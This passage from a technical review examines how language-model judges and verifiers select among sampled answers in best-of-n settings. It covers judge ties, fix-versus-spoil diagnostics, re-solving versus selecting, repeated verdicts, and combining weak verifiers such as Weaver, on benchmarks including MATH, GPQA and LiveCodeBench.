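Codex-S and Gemini 1.5 Pro on MATH gained similar amounts, but Gemini's share is more than three times as large because it had much less room to improve. Gemini's shares on MATH and AIME are close, but its gain on AIME is almost six times as large. A useful report gives both the gain and the share, along with n, because either number alone would be misleading. The share also depends on what counts as correct. For example, a judge that rightly rejects lucky guesses gets a lower share on a multiple-choice benchmark, which counts those guesses as correct.

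Selection improves accuracy less than the judgment advantage pooled across many problems would suggest, because a selector can't replace a bad answer to a hard problem with a good answer to an easy one.

### Ranking answers to the same problem

A judge can look accurate and still be useless for selection. Suppose a model answers an easy problem correctly in 9 of 10 samples and a hard problem correctly in 1 of 10. On a 10-point scale, the judge gives every answer to the easy problem a 9 and every answer to the hard one a 2. With a pass mark of 5, 18 of its 20 verdicts are right, and its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with correctness. But all answers to the same problem tie, so the selector picks at random and its share is 0% for every n.

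Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a milder version of this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, each with a reference score for quality. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the answer with the highest score won. Landesberg's "recovery" is the share extracted, calculated with average quality instead of accuracy.

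GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but 0.27 within a single prompt. Most of the agreement was about which prompts had good answers overall. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against about 25% for a random pick, and the share extracted was 21.0%.

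Easy comparisons make a judge look better still. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the four similar answers apart. Rescaling five judges' scores to match the reference more closely also raised the overall correlation, by about 23% on average, but left the share almost unchanged, since a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't change which answer scores highest.

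Ties take away more of the judge's advantage. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. To check whether the coarse scale was responsible, Landesberg rounded the scores to 20 levels, and the share did not change. Rounding could hardly have shown anything, because GPT-5 already used about 20 levels.

The reference scores measured the quality of open-ended answers, which is partly a matter of taste. On 512 mathematics problems with right-or-wrong labels, the share was still only 30%. Overall agreement was less misleading there, because most of the variation in correctness was between answers to the same problem. In the test closest to ordinary best-of-n sampling, one Llama model wrote all four answers to each prompt and GPT-4.1-mini judged them. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the share was 2.2%. This test used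 24 prompts and took its reference scores from GPT-5.2, so it only weakly suggests that candidates from one model are especially hard to rank.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers whose correct order was known in advance. To make each of the 472 pairs, a language model inserted one flaw into a copy of a research agent's work, such as an invented finding or a citation that does not support its claim. Research agents are models that search the web and write a report with citations. Two annotators checked that the flaw was present only in the copy. Fourteen judges then scored the original and the copy separately, and a judge succeeded if it gave the original the higher score.

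The best judge succeeded on 45.7% of the pairs with flawed reasoning, 54.5% of those with flawed tool use, and 47.5% of those with a flawed report. These rates can't be compared with a coin toss, because a tie counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the reasoning pairs, probably because it gave both versions the same score nearly every time. For selection, though, a tie is nearly as bad as an error, since the system must then pick at random.

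Success rates fell when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed copies at once. Some drop is inevitable, because each extra copy might tie or outscore the original. The drop was largest when the judges scored the agent's whole record of searches and reasoning, and smaller when they scored only the final report.

### Captured answers and harm done

The share extracted depends on how often the selector replaces a wrong answer with a correct one and how often it does the reverse. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, July 2026) presents a diagnostic that counts the two separately. It takes a fixed pool of candidates for each problem and uses the first candidate as the baseline. A problem is recoverable if the first candidate is wrong but another is correct. The selector's gain is the number of recoverable problems it fixes minus the number of correct first answers it spoils, divided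 by the total number of problems.

Hu's main test used LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Qwen3.6-35B wrote five programs per problem in each of three runs, for 2,888 pools in total. The first program was correct in 2,089 pools, and another 339 were recoverable. A perfect selector would therefore gain 11.7 points. Hu compared four selectors:

| Selector | Fixed (of 339) | Spoiled (of 2,089) | Gain (points) | Share |
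|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests supplied with the problem | 235 | 0 | 8.1 | 69% |
| Language model from the same family | 199 | 98 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Tests that a model wrote | 80 | 2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Smaller language model from another family | 175 | 118 | 2.0 | 17% |

The same-family model and the model-written tests had similar gains, with a difference within the margin of error, but they would suit different uses. The model fixed more than twice as many wrong programs as the tests did, but it also replaced 98 correct programs with wrong ones. The tests did so twice, partly because at least one candidate passed them in only 36% of cases, and the system usually kept the first program in the rest.

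The public tests did best because their verdicts were far more accurate, agreeing with the official grading on 93% of individual programs, compared with 53% for the model-written tests. Hu treats the public tests as close to an upper bound for a practical verifier because they come with the problem and may overlap with the tests used for grading. Hu did not measure how often the two language models misjudged individual programs, so the table shows only the results of their selections.

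Whether a selector improves accuracy also depends on how many problems are recoverable. Its rate of fixing recoverable problems, divided by its rate of spoiling correct first answers, must exceed the ratio of correct first answers to recoverable problems. On LiveCodeBench, that threshold is 2,089/339, or about 6. The same-family model fixed 58.7% of the recoverable problems and spoiled 4.7% of the correct answers, a ratio of about 12.5.

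The threshold was much higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first answer was correct in 283 of 594 pools and only 18 pools were recoverable, so the ratio of the fix rate to the spoil rate had to exceed 15.7 for selection to improve accuracy. The same-family model fixed 5 pools and spoiled 15, which lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 46.0%. It spoiled correct answers at almost the same rate as on LiveCodeBench. Even its better ratio of 12.5 would have lowered accuracy.

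Selection could recover so little because the five candidates gave the same answer in 87.5% of the pools. More varied sampling might change that. With a weaker generator, Qwen3.5-9B, the pools were even more uniform and only 0.7% were recoverable. A flat best-of-n curve on a benchmark like this is weak evidence about the judge, which had a real choice in about one pool in eight.

Hu also ran the diagnostic on 250 hard MATH problems, using a majority vote as the baseline. The same-family model fixed 17 of the vote's errors and spoiled 41 of its correct answers. The method that beat the vote treated mathematically equal answers as the same before counting them, without judging the answers. It fixed 39 errors and spoiled 4 correct answers.

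### Selecting or solving again

When a stronger model picks among a weaker model's candidates, the gain may come from its own ability to solve the problem and have little to do with judging. *Selecting or Solving?* separates these effects by running each verifier with and without the candidates. The difference in accuracy is the "Selection Increment".

The main test used 1,837 six-option multiple-choice questions from Video-Holmes, a benchmark that requires reasoning about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times. A single answer was correct 55.6% of the time, a majority vote was correct 58.9% of the time, and pass@8 was 78.8%. Five verifiers then processed the videos again and chose an answer. The table shows the verifiers' accuracy with and without the candidate answers, and the differences in percentage points.

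| Verifier | Without candidates | With candidates | Selection Increment | Compared with a random candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (self-verification) | 27.7 | 56.4 | +28.7 | +0.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5 | 51.8 | +19.3 | −3.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7 | 57.3 | +17.6 | +1.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7 | 58.6 | +10.9 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 62.0 | +7.9 | +6.4 |

Only the strongest verifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat the vote, extracting 28% of the available gain. The other four scored below the vote. Increments were larger for weaker solvers. Phi-3.5-Vision gained 19 points from seeing the candidates, but picking one at random would have scored higher. A large increment mainly shows that the candidates were better than the verifier's own answers. It isn't evidence of good judgment, and the researchers advise against reading it as a measure of merit.

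The increment of 28.7 for self-verification is too large because the first measurement cut off Qwen's responses after 1,024 tokens, which hurt its solving much more than its choosing. With a longer limit, its selected answers were correct 58.95% of the time, about the same as the majority vote's 58.90%. On TempCompass, another video benchmark, Qwen chose the most common candidate on 95.1% of the questions, so its self-verification was close to a majority vote but required processing the video again.

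GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the vote is also less certain than it looks. The scores above include correct answers that verifiers gave but none of the candidates had. Counting only answers from the pool reduces the lead from 3.1 points to 1.8, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The effect is clearer on TempCompass. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, scored 87.2% when it chose among the candidates, against 79.2% for the vote. It scored 88.3% without the candidates, so asking it the question directly would work better than using it as a verifier.

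In self-verification, the judge and the generator are the same model, so the judge can't be a stronger solver, but it does get another attempt at the problem. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (August 2026) measured the value of that attempt. Qwen3-4B-Instruct read four of its own solutions to a competition problem and then wrote an answer. In the control, the same model received only the problem and solved it again with the same settings and output limit. The test used 30 problems from AIME 2025 and 30 from HMMT, both mathematics competitions, and grouped the sets of four solutions by how many were correct.

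| Correct solutions among the four | Model reads the four solutions | Model solves again | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

Reading the solutions isn't pure selection, because the model can write an answer that none of them contains. This is how it was right 15.5% of the time when all four were wrong. The model did better in the control, where it never saw the solutions, so that figure is not evidence that it combined useful steps from flawed solutions. It wrote about 1,700 tokens per answer with the solutions in view, compared with 8,300 in the control. When it was wrong, it gave one of the displayed wrong answers 85% of the time on AIME and 89% on HMMT. The control, which had not seen those answers, gave one of them 37% and 51% of the time.

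The wrong answers may not be the whole cause. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the solutions with solutions to unrelated problems, accuracy was also 16 points lower than in the control. Long, irrelevant text in the prompt may have been enough to make the model reason less.

When two or more solutions were correct, reading them helped a great deal. Voting scored higher without further generation, though its lead over reading was not statistically significant. Judgment matters most when exactly one solution is correct, because a vote nearly always misses it. In those cases, reading the solutions beat solving the problem again by 24 points on average, but the planned test, which counts how many problems favour each method, did not confirm the gain.

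These results come from one small model and 60 problems. The comparison for sets with no correct solution depended on about 20 of those problems and only narrowly remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The sets were chosen to fill each row of the table, so averaging the rows wouldn't give the overall accuracy.

Solving a problem again can't explain every gain from self-verification. On the 15 AIME problems that Zhao and colleagues used, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved far more with self-verification than with a single attempt or a majority vote.

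### From a plateau to what a model can recognise

A plateau measures how much one model achieves with one way of judging and one set of candidates. The model may be able to recognise more correct answers than this, because a judge's scores may leave out distinctions that the model can make.

Landesberg found that, on 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 extracted 21.1% of the available gain when it scored each answer separately and 61.2% when it compared the two side by side. In 3,662 of the pairs, its separate scores were tied, though one answer was better according to the reference. When it compared those answers directly, it chose the better one 78.5% of the time, so it could tell most of them apart even though its scores didn't show this. The sample included 500 pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raises the overall shares but doesn't affect the comparison between the two methods, since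 both were tested on the same pairs.

Changing the procedure can also lower the share. In a test with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair reduced it from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 test had only 40 prompts, and its shares were far above the 21% from the main experiment, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, neither method was better in every test, and a curve based on either one could understate what the judge can recognise.

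A judge's accuracy also depends on how much text it reads at once. In *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-5.4 scored the original above the flawed copy on 22.9% of the reasoning pairs when it judged the agent's whole record, and on 56.4% when it judged one step at a time. Qwen3-32B went from 0% to 34.3%. Part of this improvement came from showing the judge the altered step. In practice, nobody knows in advance which step is flawed, and a system that scored every step would have more chances to raise a false alarm.

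Better prompts might therefore raise a plateau without any change to the model. Fine-tuning might raise it further, but it changes the model, so a higher plateau could mean that the model learned to use knowledge it already had or that it learned something new about what correct answers look like. Researchers can leave the model unchanged by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads the answer. If the probe picked better answers than the model's own verdicts did, the activations would have to contain information that the verdicts leave out. The model might still be unable to use that information when it judges, and some of the probe's success might come from patterns it learned from the labelled examples.

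A plateau can also overstate a model's judgment. If the model mostly picks the most common candidate, as Qwen did on TempCompass, its gain over a single sample comes from agreement among the candidates. A judge that solves each problem again would produce the same curve as one that finds the errors in each solution, if both accept the same answers.

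## Does more or different verification raise the plateau?

More verification raises the plateau only if it increases the ratio of the verifier's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate, because that ratio is the only property of the verifier that affects the precision ceiling. Extra verdicts on each candidate sometimes increase the ratio and sometimes reduce it. Combining many different verifiers can increase it much more, but then the model is no longer the only judge of its answers.

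### Judging each answer several times

A system can judge each candidate k times and accept it if most of the verdicts are positive. The judge in the 100-answer example accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If its errors were independent from one verdict to the next, a majority vote over nine verdicts would accept 99.9% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, which would raise the accuracy ceiling from 43% to 72%.

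Errors are rarely that independent, because some wrong answers pass a judge nearly every time. Iyengar therefore gives each candidate its own chance of passing a single verdict. As k grows, the majority accepts every candidate whose chance is above one half and rejects every candidate whose chance is below it. Majority voting thus reinforces the judge's usual verdict on each candidate, even when that verdict is wrong.

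The next table shows the ceiling for three judges, in percent. Each accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, but they differ in which wrong answers they accept. On each verdict, a judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. The model solves the problem 20% of the time.

| Which wrong answers pass | One verdict | Majority of nine | All nine positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrong answer passes 30% of the time | 43 | 72 | 100 |
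| 40% of them pass 75% of the time, the rest never | 43 | 40 | 76 |
| 30% of them always pass, the rest never | 43 | 45 | 24 |

In the second row, the majority accepts 95% of the persuasive wrong answers, so overall acceptance of wrong answers rises from 30% to 38%, a factor of 1.27. Acceptance of correct answers rises by a factor of only 1.11. Iyengar proves that a majority of k verdicts has a higher ceiling than a single verdict exactly when it raises acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than it raises acceptance of wrong ones.

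Requiring all nine verdicts to be positive works well in the second row because a persuasive answer rarely passes nine times in a row. It fails in the third row because the wrong answers always pass, so the stricter rule rejects only correct ones. It also accepts only 39% of correct answers, so the system needs more samples to get near the ceiling.

### Two panels with opposite results

Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had released. The verdicts came from eight language-model judges, which assessed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to 500 MATH problems (MATH-500) and to GPQA questions. Each call used one of the eight judges at random, and the table compares one call per answer with a majority vote over nine calls.

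| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 0.507 to 0.534 | falls by a quarter |
| Acceptance of correct answers | 0.931 to 0.955 | rises by 7% |
| Average ceiling | about 72% either way | 57% to 64% |
| Change in accuracy at N = 4, 16 and 64 | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2, +3.3 and +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the extra calls raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers by 5% and for correct answers by less than 3%. Because those rates are pooled, Iyengar also checked the condition problem by problem. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, though the average barely moved, and raised it on 86% of the GPQA questions. The gain on GPQA grows with N because precision matters more once the verifier has almost certainly accepted at least one answer.

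The difference comes from how many judges each wrong answer fools. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. The average wrong answer there passed about half of the time, and a majority vote lowers acceptance below that rate and raises it above. On GPQA, the fitted chances of passing varied much less between wrong answers, so the judges' errors behaved more like the noise in the first row of the earlier table.

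These calls went to a panel of different models. A single model that judges its own answers nine times may well repeat the same errors more often, so the GPQA result is probably an optimistic guide to self-verification. A majority vote also hides the difference between an answer that passes 95% of the time and one that passes 75% of the time. Ranking candidates by their share of positive verdicts, as Zhao and colleagues did with 50 verdicts per candidate, preserves that difference.

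### More solutions or more verdicts

Each verdict uses computing time that could have produced another solution. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared majority voting with a generative verifier, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The verifier judged each solution up to 32 times, and they chose the solution with the highest average score. They counted the computation for S solutions with V verdicts each as S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a verdict relative to a solution.

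Earlier comparisons left out the compute used for verdicts. On MATH, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but its verdicts could be twice as long as a solution, so generating one solution with 32 verdicts could take as much compute as generating 65 solutions.

The table gives compute relative to voting. The second-to-last column shows how much compute the verifier needed to match voting, and the last column shows the verifier's largest reported lead and the compute that lead required.

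| Generator and benchmark | Verifier | To match voting | Lead over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Fine-tuned copy | 8 times | 3.8% at 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Fine-tuned copy | 64 times | 5.4% at 512 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Copy fine-tuned on MATH | 16 times | Nearly double at 256 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | The generator itself | 4 times | 1.7% at 64 times |
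| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | The generator itself | Not given | 2.5% at 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | The generator itself | 4 times | 2.5% at 16 times |

Only the last three rows show self-verification in the strict sense, with a prompt and no further training. The pattern also held for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The fine-tuned copies were trained on verifications that GPT-4o wrote with access to the reference solution, so part of their judgment came from outside the model. Singhi and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, when only prompted to verify, needed up to 16 times as much compute as its fine-tuned copy to reach the same accuracy.

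Some of these leads rest on very few problems. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a lead of 3.8% is at most five problems. The GPQA test used 64 questions, so a lead of 2.5% is fewer than two. The near-doubling on AIME is more interesting because the verifier had trained only on easier problems. On MATH, the fine-tuned Llama verifier also helped most on the hardest problems, where its relative improvement over voting reached 30%. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so beyond that point a verifier that recognises rare correct answers can improve on it.

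Singhi and colleagues also measured accuracy for many combinations of solutions and verdicts, then fitted power laws to the best combination at each budget C. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its fine-tuned verifier, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verdicts per solution as C^0.39. With 16 times the budget, this system should therefore draw about five times as many solutions and judge each about three times as often. The exponents differed for the other two models, but the number of solutions grew faster than the number of verdicts per solution in every case.

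Iyengar adapted this rule to the panel of eight judges and compared it with simpler ones, counting each verdict the same as a solution toward the budget. The table shows how many points less accurate each rule was than the best choice in hindsight, averaged over budgets of 16 to 1,024 units per problem.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine verdicts per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
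| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Number chosen from a labelled pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Nine verdicts were never the best choice because they left too little of the budget for solutions. This was true even on GPQA, where they raised the plateau. The power law did well on MATH-500 and worse on GPQA. Iyengar cautions that this comparison tests how well the power law transfers, since Singhi and colleagues derived it for a single generator with a generative verifier.

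### Combining many weak verifiers

Combining different verifiers can raise the ceiling further than repeating one verifier's verdicts, provided the verifiers make different mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language-model judges with up to 72 billion parameters. Averaging their scores works badly because the verifiers vary so much in quality. When each verifier selected answers alone, the best and worst differed in accuracy by up to 37.5 points.

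Weaver gives more weight to better verifiers without needing many labelled answers. It first rescales all the scores to the same range and turns them into yes-or-no votes, using thresholds set on a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions. It drops verifiers that say yes, or no, almost regardless of the answer. Then it estimates the remaining verifiers' error rates from how often they agree. If verifiers i and j make independent errors, the chance that both accept an answer is

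p × t_i × t_j + (1 − p) × f_i × f_j,

where p is the share of correct answers, which the labelled sample provides. Weaver can measure the left-hand side of this equation, the rate of joint acceptance, without any labels. With 33 verifiers there are hundreds of pairs, and Weaver searches for the values of t and f that fit all the agreement rates best. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, each no vote multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f), and the answer with the highest odds wins.

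The following percentages are for 100 answers per question from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 78.0 | 42.9 | 69.9 |
| Self-verification | 78.1 | 43.1 | 69.5 |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 71.4 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 74.4 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 90.2 |
| Pass@100 | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.0 |

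Weaver closed most of the oracle gap on all three benchmarks, while self-verification barely differed from taking the first sample. Weaver therefore found far more of the correct answers among the same 100 candidates than self-verification or voting did. Most of its judgments came from other models, and Lu and colleagues also found larger gains when a different model did the verifying. Going from one verifier to 15 raised accuracy by up to 8.5%, but with diminishing returns, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard examples. Weaver's estimates assume that verifiers make independent errors, and shared biases violate that assumption.

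Weaver's result on GPQA Diamond looks sensitive to how its verifiers are filtered and its thresholds set. It scored 52.0% with every verifier kept and 72.7% after dropping those that accept or reject nearly everything. A fixed threshold of 0.5 also gave 52.0%, compared with 67.1% for thresholds set on 1% of the questions and 72.7% for thresholds set on 5%. On MATH-500, the same threshold choices moved the score by only about four points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored a version that groups questions by the observed share of correct answers, which would be unknown for new questions.

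Iyengar's reanalysis of the released scores found a similar split between the benchmarks. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time for 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% for the answer selected by the panel of judges. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, which is less than the 46–49% from a single judge call and 29 points below the published figure for GPQA Diamond. The two tests used different versions of Llama and different sets of GPQA questions, which may explain part of the 29-point gap, but Iyengar does not account for it.

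Running 33 verifiers on every candidate also takes a lot of computing. To reduce this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's scores. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computing for verification. They trained it on four fifths of each benchmark and tested it on the rest (about 40 questions for GPQA Diamond), so it may do less well on other kinds of problem.

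### The same answers in a different form

A verifier's choice can also depend on how the candidates are written. In *Correct but Unselectable*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the generator and a copy fine-tuned to say yes or no to solutions of GSM8K problems as the selector. They split accuracy into pass@k and the chance that the selector picks a correct candidate when there is one. Any change in the second factor at the same pass@k is due to the selection.

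The cleanest test replaced "Final answer:" with "Option" before the chosen letter in answers to MMLU-Pro questions, leaving the reasoning and the letter unchanged. Verifiers trained on both forms changed their selection on 9.9% of the 381 questions that qualified for the test. Overall accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a point because the changes helped about as often as they hurt. The result shows that the verifiers' scores respond to something other than correctness, but it doesn't show that either form is better.

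Ma and colleagues raised accuracy on 512 MMLU-Pro questions from 19.9% to 22.5% by removing duplicates and leftover fragments of instructions from the candidates. The selector got 17 questions right that it had previously missed and missed 4 that it had previously gotten right, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy was still far below pass@k, which stayed at 55.5%.

Adding candidates could make selection worse, even when there were few of them. On GSM8K, when a verifier that began as the generator chose from 16 candidates instead of 8, pass@k rose from 63.9% to 82.5% but accuracy fell from 36.3% to 33.0%. The chance of picking a correct candidate when one was available dropped from 57% to 40%.

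The largest gains that Ma and colleagues report come from a method that completes unfinished answers and converts them to the required form. On GPQA Diamond, it raised accuracy from 5.6% to 19.2%. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the original system's main problem was answers that the grader could not read. Pass@k also rose from 19% to 45%, so better selection alone does not explain the gain. In a separate comparison on GPQA, a simpler method that forces the model to finish with a valid option letter scored 29.8%, against 23.2% for the completion method.

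With both remedies applied to the MMLU-Pro questions, pass@k rose from 62.3% to 68.2%, but accuracy fell from 30.3% to 28.1%. On a multiple-choice test, turning an unreadable answer into a valid letter raises pass@k even if the letter is a guess.

### Choosing n and the threshold from a pilot

A small set of labelled answers shows how many samples are worth drawing. By the success formula, one more sample after the first N raises accuracy by a(1 − s)^N, where a is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted and s is the chance that the verifier accepts it. In the 100-answer example, the sixth sample adds 1.2 percentage points and the ninth adds 0.2. The average gain over the pilot problems can then be compared with the cost of another sample.

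The acceptance threshold changes both a and s, so the best threshold depends on N. In Iyengar's test on SWE-Bench Verified, the filter rejected about 23% of the correct patches, which cut the share of issues resolved with one patch from 32.5% to 25.1%. The share would have stayed at 32.5% if the system had submitted its only patch even after a rejection, instead of submitting nothing.

Stricter thresholds help only with more patches per issue. Iyengar tested how well a pilot finds the right setting by choosing among no filter and thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on half of 492 issues, then scoring the choices on the other half. Averaged over 1 to 16 patches per issue, always using 0.5 scored 2.6 points below the best choice in hindsight, and never filtering scored 3.6 below. Choosing from the pilot, with error rates that varied by issue, scored 0.3 below.

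With two or more patches, submitting the highest-rated one did better than using any of the thresholds, and its lead was 4.4 points at 16 patches. Part of this advantage comes from always submitting a patch. But the accuracy of the top-scored sample can fall at large n, and a pilot with 32 samples per problem would have covered only the rising part of Cobbe and colleagues' curve. A pilot can therefore justify a value of n within the range it covers, but not one far beyond it, unless there is independent reason to trust the verifier's highest scores.

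Iyengar also proves a bound on how much accuracy can be lost by choosing an option from a pilot. With 70 pilot problems and 13 options, the bound allows a loss of 60 points from sampling error alone, which is too large to be useful. The argument for small pilots relies instead on the measured losses, which were mostly well under one point, and on the pilot resembling the problems and model used in deployment.

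The same labelled answers can be used to choose a verifier. On the data in Iyengar's reanalysis, comparing Weaver's scores with a single judge's would have led to choosing Weaver on MATH-500 and the judge on GPQA.
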